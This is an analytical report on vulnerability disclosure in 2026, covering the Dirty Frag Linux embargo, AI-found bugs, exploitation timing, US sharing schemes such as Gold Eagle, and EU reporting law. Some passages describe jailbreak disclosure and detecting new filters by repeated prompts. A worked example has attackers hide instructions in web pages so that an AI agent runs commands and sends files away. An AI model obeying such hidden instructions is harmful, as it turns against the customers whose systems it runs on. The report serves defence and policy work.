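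The Decoder attributes the embargo's collapse to independent discovery, and the iTnews headline suggests the same. But SiCk, who published the exploit, gives a different explanation in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), and describes reading the public ESP fix after another researcher, Brad Spengler, had pointed out its resemblance to Copy Fail. SiCk then built an exploit from the fix, without any contact with the embargo's members or knowledge of the May 12 date. SiCk also told iTnews that no AI was involved in finding the flaw.

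SiCk has an obvious interest in denying a leak, but the fix was public two days before the exploit, and Spengler's remark was public too. James (2026), who works on the Gentoo distribution, accepted the correction in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* and said it showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk spoke only for "at least one" of the exploits in circulation, so somebody else may have learned of the flaw another way. Still, the best explanation for the embargo's collapse is that someone read the public fix.

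Independent discovery did happen, although it didn't break the embargo. A second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, reported the ESP flaw about nine hours after Kim.

The embargo began too late to protect much. Kim's patches had been public for a week before the distributions heard of the flaws, and the patch descriptions had to be clear enough for maintainers to check the repair. The embargo mainly kept private the fact that the bugs were dangerous, along with a finished exploit.

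The kernel's rules encourage this order of events. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* tells finders not to contact linux-distros until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The distributions' embargo starts with the first message and normally lasts no more than 14 days, so if finders wrote earlier, it could end before a fix exists. For a flaw this serious, though, the maintainers could have reviewed the patch privately. The rules let them withhold a finished fix for 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if the finder or an affected party asks. Distributions could have used that time to build and test their packages.

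Some fixes were also published during earlier embargoes. Jericho (2026) recalls in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that OpenBSD published its fixes for KRACK, a set of flaws in Wi-Fi encryption, before other vendors were ready. One vendor also quietly released early fixes for the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, hoping nobody would recognise them.

Openwall's records give some idea of how often embargoes fail, which these examples don't show. Members of linux-distros received 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, and the median time to publication was 6.7 days. Nine of the reports up to July 6 concerned the Linux kernel. Two of those nine embargoes, including Dirty Frag's, failed within four hours. The other seven lasted roughly until the planned date or beyond it. That is a high failure rate in a small sample, but it doesn't support the claim that embargoes no longer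 work. The records can't show whether attackers learned of the other seven reports before publication.

### The case against 90 days

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that the usual 90-day disclosure period no longer protects anyone. According to The Decoder, Anand reported a flaw in April 2026 that let customers of an online store pay nothing, and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn published patches for React, a common tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes.

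The first story shows that many people can now find the same flaw at almost the same time. Anand reasonably asks how many others found it and told nobody. But people remember an eleventh report of a flaw better than an ordinary first report, so the story doesn't show how common duplicate discoveries are for a typical flaw.

The chance that at least one other finder comes across a flaw during an embargo depends heavily on that rate. The table shows this chance, assuming that discoveries happen at random, at a constant average rate.

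| Average time until someone else finds it | 5-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days, roughly the rate in Anand's story | 71% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 60 days | 8% | 39% | 78% |
| 1 year | 1% | 8% | 22% |

A flaw like the one in the online store can't stay private for even a working week, but one that takes others a year to find will usually stay private for 90 days. Other people who find a flaw aren't necessarily attackers. The ten people who found the flaw before Anand all reported it, as Chen did with Dirty Frag.

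The React exploit is weaker evidence against a 90-day period, even though it took Anand only half an hour. The exploit could crash a test application but not take it over. Anand also started from a published patch, and the 90 days are mostly for the time before a patch exists. Fast exploits are a reason for operators to install patches sooner, and for vendors that share code to publish their fixes together. They are a reason to shorten the private period only if attackers can see the fix during it, as they could with Dirty Frag.

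People who receive many reports provide better evidence that flaws are often rediscovered. Willy Tarreau, who works with the kernel's security team, wrote that the team went from receiving two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He added in the same comment, reproduced in Willison (2026), that most reports were now correct and that duplicates arrived daily, which had never happened before. The industry has seen duplicates before. Jericho cites a Windows flaw that at least six parties had found independently by 2009.

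On May 6, the day before the Dirty Frag embargo collapsed, Linux creator Linus Torvalds proposed treating every security bug found by AI as public. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, gave the idea qualified support. The kernel's rules now treat these bugs as public because, in the security team's experience, several researchers often find the same one on the same day. Finders must still leave the reproducer, the program that triggers the bug, out of public messages and share it privately if maintainers ask. Public reporting helps maintainers avoid duplicate work, but a skilled attacker may be able to write a reproducer from the description.

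Torvalds called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Daily duplicate reports support his claim for the easier bugs, but they are weaker evidence for bugs that only one person has reported. The security team has not published what share of AI-found bugs are reported more than once.

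### The case for keeping some coordination

Red Hat, which sells one of the largest distributions, defends embargoes by arguing that immediate disclosure leaves customers defenceless until someone develops, tests and packages a fix. For example, when the Copy Fail exploit appeared, the kernel already had a fix, but many users couldn't install it through their distribution, and attacks began within two days. Giving distributions a week's notice would probably have helped.

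Volunteers who gain nothing from embargoes make arguments similar to those of Red Hat, which has a commercial interest in early access to such reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to Openwall's public security list, Dahlman (2026) replied to Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation, who was tempted to stop using embargoes for AI-found flaws. Dahlman pointed out that AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them as easy to fix. Publishing everything immediately would interrupt maintainers more often and could slow the fixes down.

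Dahlman also distinguishes between a flaw that a small model can find on a home computer and one that takes Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. This is a better test than whether AI was involved, but the cost can be misleading. Jericho quotes the security company Aisle, which gave eight small, cheap models the code containing a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight detected it, but Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, and searching a whole operating system for that code is a large part of the cost.

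Secrecy causes problems for the maintainers too. Stanley (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that processes for private handling were "bursting at the seams". According to the kernel's rules, a small private group is also less likely to write the best fix, because it can overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely.

A public patch can also go wrong. According to an analysis that Solar Designer (2026) forwarded in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Kim later found that the ESP fix of May 5 had accidentally opened another way to take over a machine, and the flaw stayed in the kernel for about nine days. More testing might have caught it, but a private group would not necessarily have done that testing.

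Several projects have shortened their embargoes instead of abandoning them. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported on or after August 1. It called the kernel's policy "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to fix everything urgently. GNOME also thought 30 days would suit it better than 90 even without AI, because outside contributors sometimes write a fix once a flaw is public.

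*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed the makers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that run the internet's address system, among those who seemed to share Stanley's doubts. Yet according to Openwall's records, the makers of BIND and Unbound each gave distributions two days' private notice of new flaws they published that same week. Such short notice gives distributions time to prepare packages and leaves little time for leaks.

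### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

The stories about 30-minute exploits and four-hour embargoes concern unusual cases. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on known flaws, has counted more widely. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, gives its results for the first half of 2026:

- Of 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI-assisted discovery, 14 had confirmed exploitation, or 1.3%. This was about the same rate as for flaws in general.
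- The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier.
- Attackers exploited about 23% on or before the day of disclosure.

The second and third figures must cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Joos writes that attackers exploit half of all flaws within 80 days, which can't be right if they ever exploit only about 1.3%. If they exploit 23% of that 1.3% by the day of disclosure, that is about 0.3% of all flaws, or one in 330.

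That small share is the most useful figure in the dispute over embargoes, because it puts an upper limit on how often secrecy is known to have failed to prevent attacks. Even 0.3% is probably too high, since it includes attacks that began a few hours after publication and flaws that nobody had reported privately. But VulnCheck can count only detected attacks. A flaw that gives control of most Linux machines is also much more attractive to attackers than the typical flaw in the count, so 0.3% is not a good estimate of its risk.

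The 1.3% may also rise, because half of the known exploitation takes more than 80 days to appear, and flaws published in June had been public for only a few weeks when VulnCheck finished counting. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounts for 126 published entries and one confirmed attack in VulnCheck's data, but many of the project's findings were still private or had only recently been published.

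The fall from 120 days to 80 suggests that attackers have become faster. But if VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of the first attack, a rise in the number of new flaws would lower the median even if attackers took just as long with each one, because more of the flaws they could attack would be recent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) supports the first explanation, concluding that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

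Published times to exploitation can differ widely even when they are all correct. Some are counted from the patch and others from disclosure. The mean is also especially sensitive to attacks before disclosure, which count as negative times. Suppose attackers first exploit five flaws 400 days before disclosure, on the day of disclosure, and 80, 100 and 120 days after it. The median is 80 days, but the mean is minus 20. The mean alone would suggest that attackers usually exploit flaws before disclosure, although they did so with only one of the five.

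For an operator, the early attacks matter more than the median. Attacks on Langflow began within 20 hours of the advisory, so a company that planned around the 80-day median would have patched far too late. Cloudflare restarts the servers at the edge of its network with a new kernel over a four-week cycle. Fixes usually reach stable kernel releases several weeks before a flaw becomes widely known, so Cloudflare normally has them in place by then. With Dirty Frag, the exploit came only two days after the ESP fix. A company that restarted its servers evenly over four weeks would have reached about 7% of them in that time.

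### What AI developers can still hold back

Open-source AI software such as Ray and Langflow has the same problem as Linux, because anyone can read a fix in the public code, and attackers can ask an AI model to check each change for security fixes. Maintainers should prepare the fix privately where they can, then publish the fix, the new version and the warning together, since an embargo that continues after the fix is public mostly keeps operators from learning about the vulnerability.

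Outsiders never see the code of a fix to a hosted model. An attacker can still notice a new filter by sending the same prompts every day and seeing which ones the model starts to refuse. This might reveal the subject of a jailbreak, but much less about the method than a patch does. By then the method should no longer work on that model.

A jailbreak that one developer has filtered may still work on other companies' models, as many jailbreaks do. The developer should therefore warn those companies by the time it installs the filter, but shouldn't delay the filter until they are ready. Waiting would leave its users exposed just to hide a change that outsiders can barely interpret.

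How long to withhold the method from the public depends mainly on how easily someone else could find it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe universal jailbreaks that combine simple public techniques, and a developer should assume that others will soon find these jailbreaks. A jailbreak that took months of expert work, or that depends on confidential details of the safeguards, can probably stay private for longer. Developers could test these guesses by recording how often a second person reports the same jailbreak and how many days later. The record would miss people who find a jailbreak and tell nobody, but several reports of the same jailbreak in the first week would be good reason to stop relying on secrecy.

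An embargo on a flaw in an open-weight model has no natural end, because downloaded copies stay unfixed. A few weeks of secrecy can still give companies that host the model time to add their own filters. After that, secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the method.

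## Government sharing centres in the United States: the AI playbook, the planned AI-ISAC and Gold Eagle

A company that wants to warn others about a flaw without publishing it needs someone to pass the warning on. Since January 2025 the US government has put forward three ways to do this. CISA published a playbook for sharing reports of attacks on AI systems. The White House proposed a sharing centre for AI threats, which does not seem to have opened. In July 2026 the government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant mainly for flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software.

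### The 2025 playbook

CISA works with companies and other governments through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). In its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), CISA asks JCDC members to share information "early and often" because AI systems are complex and the root causes of their security problems are hard to find. The earlier calculation supports this advice when checks are slow.

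If a bank notices that its AI assistant has run commands hidden in a web page, the bank can report this to CISA before it knows the cause. CISA triages the report and enriches it, for example by comparing it with other reports and adding what it knows about the attackers. It then shares the result with partners who may face the same attack.

The bank partly controls how widely its warning is shared. Security teams label information using the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. A bank in a hurry may choose a strict label to be safe, and CISA must then ask permission before warning a hospital that runs the same assistant. The bank could avoid this delay by sending two versions, a restricted one with its own details and a short general warning that CISA can forward immediately.

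The playbook is voluntary and sets no deadline for any of these steps, so a company can take a month to report. CISA doesn't promise to finish its own analysis within a set time either.

A time limit applies only if the report becomes a disclosure case. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows the agency to publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact a vendor that doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, though it may wait longer. The 45 days start at the first attempt at contact, so a report that spends two weeks in triage beforehand could stay private for 59 days before the agency can publish.

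The playbook covers attacks on AI systems, but not AI fairness or ethics. The bank's report is clearly within its scope. It is less clear whether the playbook covers a jailbreak that gets a model to give out instructions for a biological weapon, because nobody has broken into anything.

### The proposed AI-ISAC

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a group whose members, usually from one industry, warn each other about attacks. Banks, hospitals and technology companies each have one. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

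The AI-ISAC had apparently not opened by September 2026. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley's guide to the schemes that companies could join, covers federal, state and private efforts but no AI-ISAC. The White House didn't mention one when it announced Gold Eagle in July.

Existing sharing centres argue, with some justification, that a new one would duplicate their work. The bank in the example already has a centre for its industry, with staff who know which systems banks run and whom to call at night. A separate AI centre would need its own members, rules and contacts, and the bank would have to decide whether a flaw in an AI assistant counts as a banking problem or an AI problem. If it reported to only one centre, the other might learn of the flaw late.

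But an industry centre receives reports of only part of an attack on a model that many industries use. Suppose six centres have 100 members each, and each member has an independent 1% chance of noticing a new attack in its first week. Each centre has only a 26% chance of receiving at least two reports, which might be enough to show that the first was not an isolated fault. Someone who received the reports from all 600 members would have a 98% chance.

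This is a good argument for pooling the reports, though not necessarily for a new organisation. The six centres could get the same benefit by automatically sending each other a short description of every AI attack. They would need to agree on a common format and on what recipients may do with the information, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum have done for their own exchange. An AI-ISAC would be more useful if it supplied specialists that an industry centre can't afford, such as people who can tell whether a strange answer came from an attack or an ordinary model error.

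### How Gold Eagle handles a report

President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, on June 2, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security. Gold Eagle is a joint effort of the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. The White House (2026) announced its launch on July 14 and said it had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities.

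Early accounts of how reports move through Gold Eagle were confusing. The Record quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as describing one platform for intake, which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped to build, and a coordination hub inside the clearinghouse. The hub is evidently VINCE, CERT/CC's case system, although The Record calls it "VINTS". The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive called VINCE the core of the programme. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle within VINCE. A reader could easily conclude that reports enter VINCE first, then go to Gold Eagle for sorting.

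CISA's August 14 description gives the opposite order. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates. Those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, where the developer and the coordinators can work on them. Gold Eagle is for large numbers of AI-assisted findings, and CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep sending them straight to VINCE.

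CISA lists validation before the removal of duplicates, but the steps may not happen in that order. Grouping likely duplicates first would be quicker, since one successful test could then cover 20 copies of the same report.

Software that grouped reports by comparing only their summaries might have discarded the report of the second Langflow flaw as a copy of the first. Even a true duplicate can contain new information. GitLab's withdrawn advisory on Ray, for example, listed a wider range of versions. Gold Eagle should therefore merge the details of duplicate reports instead of keeping only the first.

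It is also unclear how much checking "validation" involves. Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, said on October 28 that "I need to see proof" before telling anyone to act, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Gazlay wanted to know whether an attacker could use the flaw and which systems it would affect. That standard is sensible for ordering an emergency patch, but it is too demanding for a private request to search the logs and hard to reconcile with the playbook's advice to share early and often. Gold Eagle could follow both the standard and the advice if it labelled each warning to show how much it had been checked.

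Gold Eagle could shorten the developer's check by sending its test program, the exact version it tested and the result. When there is evidence of attacks, it could also forward the report to the developer as soon as it arrives. Forwarding every report immediately would send projects such as curl the same flood of reports that the clearinghouse is supposed to reduce.

### Whether flaws in AI models are in scope

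The executive order directs the clearinghouse to handle "software vulnerabilities". In most descriptions of Gold Eagle, "AI" refers to how flaws are found. Wiley's guide describes its subject as AI-discovered software vulnerabilities, and CISA's fact sheet, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting".

Flaws in programs that run or connect AI models should qualify for Gold Eagle, because those programs are software. If someone used an AI tool to find the missing login in Ray, Gold Eagle would be a natural place to send the report. A jailbreak of a model has no clear place there. Even if the clearinghouse had been running in June, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably have been outside its main purpose, although Anthropic later promised to join.

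The law doesn't seem to prevent CISA from accepting reports of jailbreaks. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a statute that defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. A prompt that gets past a model's classifiers arguably exploits such an attribute. But the same statute limits CISA's authority to vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, which might include those in a model that a power company uses but not those in a chatbot for writing poems.

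To test jailbreaks, Gold Eagle would need model access and specialists as well as legal authority, but none of the published descriptions mentions the access or the specialists. Until it has both, a finder would do better to contact the developers directly or use FLARE-AI.

### Whether better sorting speeds up repairs

Security specialists who are sceptical of Gold Eagle mostly accept that it could sort reports well, but doubt that this would get many more flaws fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* quotes one of them, Krell, who says that every security team they have worked with already had more repairs than it could complete. Krell argues that coordination doesn't supply engineers or time to take systems offline. Krell's best evidence is CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which has more than 1,600 entries. CISA has already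 sorted these by evidence of attack, and federal agencies are still missing their deadlines for fixing them.

Luta Security makes a similar criticism, comparing a disclosure programme that lacks internal processes to "an organism without a digestive system". SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate repairs, without the power to direct companies to make them.

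Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security testing company Cobalt, replies in the same Infosecurity Magazine article that duplicate scanning takes up time analysts could spend on fixes. The amount of time lost depends on how long each report takes to check. Suppose a team has 400 hours a month and receives 100 reports, 40 of them duplicates, and each repair takes ten hours. If checking a report takes one hour, the team can fix 30 flaws. Removing the duplicates beforehand raises that to 34, which still leaves 26 of the 60 distinct flaws unfixed that month. If each check takes three hours, removing the duplicates raises the number of repairs from 10 to 22. Removing duplicates therefore helps most in projects like curl, where understanding a report takes longer than fixing the bug.

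Ranking can help more than either figure suggests. Suppose ten of the 60 flaws are dangerous. A team that fixes 30 at random will fix about five of the dangerous ones, while a team with a perfect ranking will fix all ten, even if it fixes nothing else. Krell is right that the backlog would remain, but most of the danger would be gone.

Real rankings are far from perfect, as the model's severity ratings in Project Glasswing showed, and they can go out of date. Gazlay says most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored, but also described how CISA's team used a frontier AI model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. A flaw that Gold Eagle ranks at the bottom of the list may belong at the top two months later, so the clearinghouse would have to keep reassessing old reports.

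Gazlay advised agencies to concentrate on systems that face the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to use. Agencies can check immediately whether a system faces the internet, but evidence that attackers are using a flaw can come too late, as it did for Langflow. Agencies should therefore prioritize easily exploited flaws on exposed servers even before any attack is known.

### Missing times and case counts

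Neither CISA nor the White House seems to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were real, or how long each step takes. The nearest figure is for planned capacity. Gazlay said the platform is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI to sort incoming reports.

It does show why the government wants to automate the first check. If 200,000 reports arrived in a year and a person spent 15 minutes on each, checking them would take about 28 people working full time. But if 40,000 of the reports were true and the software wrongly rejected 2% of them, 800 real flaws would be lost unless the finders could appeal.

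The government could publish the median time from receiving a report to opening a VINCE case, and from opening the case to the developer's first reply, without revealing anything about a particular flaw. These figures would settle much of the argument over where reports are delayed. If most of the delay came after the developer replied, Krell's objection would look much stronger.

Companies have also lacked basic information about how Gold Eagle will treat their reports. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had released no guidance on how to take part, what confidentiality would apply or how it would set priorities. CISA's August release gave some information on how to take part. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO that companies might still hesitate to report flaws, particularly unfixed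 ones, because they had little detail about their legal protection.

Finders may also worry that the government will keep an unfixed flaw for its own use. The United States uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or hold it back for purposes such as intelligence. CISA's disclosure policy exempts the reports it collects from that procedure, and the exemption probably covers reports sent to VINCE. Because the Department of War is a partner in Gold Eagle, CISA should state plainly that the exemption also covers reports that are still in Gold Eagle's queue or never become a VINCE case.

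### Legal protection for sharing

The main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats and defences with the government or each other under the Act's rules. It also gives them protection under competition law, protects the confidentiality of what they share, and limits how regulators can use it. Officials told The Record that the Act makes Gold Eagle possible.

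Congress extended the protections again in a temporary funding bill, so they didn't end on September 30, 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). They now last until December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

| Date | What happened to the Act |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | It expires |
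| November 12, 2025 | Congress revives it until January 30, 2026 |
| Early 2026 | It lapses briefly, then Congress extends it to September 30 |
| September 2026 | Congress extends it to December 11 |

The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In a letter of November 1, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. A vote to start debate on the Senate version failed in July, and debate had still not begun by the date of the letter. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has also held up a long renewal over concerns about free speech.

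Without the Act, companies could still report flaws. CERT/CC was coordinating disclosure decades before Congress passed it. But a company's lawyers would have more to check before each message, such as whether a customer could sue over it or a regulator could use it as evidence. A two-day review would be too slow for a flaw like Langflow's. Each company that passed the warning on might need its own review. Some would probably remove technical details to get approval faster, and recipients would then have to ask for them.

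The evidence on the effects of the 2025 lapse is mixed. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* says the expiry changed how organisations should approach sharing, though law firms have some interest in reaching that conclusion. Computer Weekly reports that the effect on sharing appears to have been limited. But the lapse lasted only about six weeks, and companies with existing agreements may have carried on because they expected Congress to renew the Act. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that companies which had stopped sharing might not start again under a two-month extension.

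The Act's repeated short extensions may harm Gold Eagle more than they harm older arrangements, because companies are still deciding whether to join it. A company can prepare for legal uncertainty by agreeing on what it will send, who may approve it and which details to leave out. Wiley's guide suggests that contracts with Gold Eagle could supply some of the protection if the Act lapsed or didn't fully cover the programme. These contracts would be most useful if companies signed them before they had an urgent flaw to report.

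## Reporting deadlines in law: the European Union and California

Reporting a flaw to Gold Eagle is voluntary. Since September 11, 2026, the European Union has required companies that sell software to report any flaw in it that they know attackers are using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, which is often too little time to find the cause, so the law requires them to send what they know at first and the rest in later reports. EU rules on AI and a California law also set reporting deadlines, but most apply only after serious harm.

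### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 started earlier. Manufacturers must report severe incidents, such as an attacker getting malicious code into a product, and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. These duties also cover products that manufacturers sold years ago and no longer support.

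Manufacturers must report a flaw, however serious, only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under European Commission guidance from July 2026, the 24 hours start once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

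Logs that show an attack can be enough to meet this standard. A coherent report alone is not enough, but nobody has to reproduce the flaw. This suits AI flaws, which can be hard to reproduce.

| Stage | Deadline | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Its name, the product and a title, plus the EU countries where the product is available, if known |
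| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the exploit, what the manufacturer has done, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | A full description, the severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attacker |

For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

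Article 14 sets no deadline for a fix. The 14 days for the final report start once a fix or a workaround is available, so the report may be due before a patch exists. If the manufacturer never produces either, the 14 days never start, although the authorities can ask for an interim report.

### How the report travels

The manufacturer files one report on ENISA's platform and addresses it to a national computer security incident response team, normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes its product security decisions. A US developer with no EU office reports to the team in the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its main importer, main distributor or most of its users. A report sent to the wrong team may be invalid, and the manufacturer then has to file it again, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for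 actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A company should therefore identify the right team before an emergency.

ENISA normally sees the report when the national team does. The team must then forward it without delay to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The Act doesn't require the team to reproduce the flaw first, so the team should add much less delay than a bounty platform or coordinator that checks each report.

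The team may hold a report back in exceptional cases. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), if the danger comes from what the report contains, the risk of sharing must outweigh the benefit, and restrictions such as a strict Traffic Light Protocol label must be inadequate. At least one of these conditions must also be met:

- the manufacturer expects to have a fix or guidance for users within 72 hours;
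- the report contains enough detail for someone to build an exploit;
- the team can tell the others enough to protect people without sending the full report;
- the team is already handling the flaw through coordinated disclosure.

If the promised fix doesn't arrive within 72 hours, the first condition ends and the team must share the report. The second condition has no fixed time limit and can last until a fix or guidance exists. It is also likely to apply to the flaws that are easiest to exploit, which other countries need to hear about soonest. For those flaws, the team should usually rely on the third condition and send the protective steps without the details of the exploit.

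### Which AI products the Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers AI software that users download or install, but usually not a chatbot that they use through a website. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a remote service counts as part of a product if the product needs the service for one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the service or had it developed. So a developer's hosted model would probably count when the developer's own desktop agent depends on it, though a web chat using the same model would not.

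A company that builds its agent on somebody else's model must still report attacks on the agent, because the duty covers flaws in third-party components. If attackers exploit the same component in ten companies' products, all ten must report. A company that uses the component but has seen no attack on its own product doesn't have to.

The Act mostly exempts free open-source software unless its developer makes money from it. Organisations that support such software for commercial use, which the Act calls stewards, must report from December 11, 2027. The developers of free tools such as Ray and Langflow may therefore not have to report until then.

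Most jailbreaks probably don't count as exploitation, even when the model runs on the user's own computer, because that user owns the system and so has the owner's permission. Someone who takes over another person's agent with text hidden in a web page is acting without the owner's permission.

### An exploited AI agent, hour by hour

Suppose a German company sells a downloadable AI agent in Germany, France and Spain, and attackers start using hidden text in web pages to make it run commands.

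| Time | Hours since the company became aware | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 4:30 p.m. | – | A customer writes that the agent has sent files to an unknown address |
| Friday, 7 p.m. | 0 | An engineer finds the hidden instructions, and the commands that followed, in two customers' logs |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | 1 | The company files its early warning and marks it as sensitive |
| Friday, 9 p.m. | 2 | The company emails its customers, telling them to switch off web browsing |
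| Saturday, 7 p.m. | 24 | Deadline for the early warning |
| Sunday, 11 a.m. | 40 | An engineer reproduces the attack |
| Monday, 7 a.m. | 60 | The company files the fuller notification and promises a patch on Wednesday |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | 72 | Deadline for the notification |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | 110 | The company releases the patch |
| Friday, 9 p.m., two weeks after the email | 338 | Final report due, if the email counts as a protective measure |

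If the company had waited to reproduce the attack before telling customers, the customers would have heard 38 hours later. If only the patch counts as a protective measure, the final report is due on the second Wednesday after the patch is released.

The German team could hold back Monday's notification from the French and Spanish teams because a patch was due within 72 hours. If the patch were late, the team would have to share the notification by Thursday at 7 a.m. Until then, the other teams might have only Friday's early warning, which needs to contain little more than the names of the company and the agent. They could do more if the warning had one extra sentence about switching off web browsing.

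The early warning would be due later if the customer had written at 6:30 p.m. on Friday, after the support desk had closed. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, an article by a law firm, says that companies don't need weekend staff and that a message nobody has noticed doesn't start the 24 hours. If someone read the message at 9 a.m. on Monday and the assessment again took two and a half hours, the early warning would be due on Tuesday at 11:30 a.m., 89 hours after the customer wrote.

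Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of the company Copla, would count a company as aware sooner. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026), he says that a company knows of an attack once a customer has told its account manager, even if the security team hasn't heard. The Commission's test allows time for an assessment, but a company that leaves a message unread in a sales inbox may struggle to show that it assessed the message immediately. Bakas recommends giving one person, and a backup, the authority to start the reporting clock.

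### The first months

ENISA opened the platform on the day the duty began. It accepts reports only through a web form, so companies can't file them automatically from their own systems. Six days before it opened, ComplexDiscovery reported that ENISA had not yet published the platform's address and was telling companies to wait if the platform was down. An outage could therefore delay a warning that a manufacturer was ready to send.

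The platform also doesn't record when a manufacturer became aware that attackers were exploiting a flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act. Companies have to keep their own evidence of when they became aware. Until ENISA adds the field, the platform's data can't show how many reports met the 24-hour deadline.

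On December 1, heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported that the German government's first review had found the reporting processes running but problems with testing bodies and capacity. No official count of the reports filed since September seems to be public. ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028, so it may be some time before anyone can tell whether the early warnings help defenders act sooner.

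Lawyers also disagree about the penalties. Addleshaw Goddard says that a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But ComplexDiscovery points out that the article on penalties is not among the parts of the Act that took effect early, so the fines may apply only from December 2027.

### The AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by their level of risk. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. A separate, voluntary code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can follow it to meet the Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. They report to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate,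 to national authorities.

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

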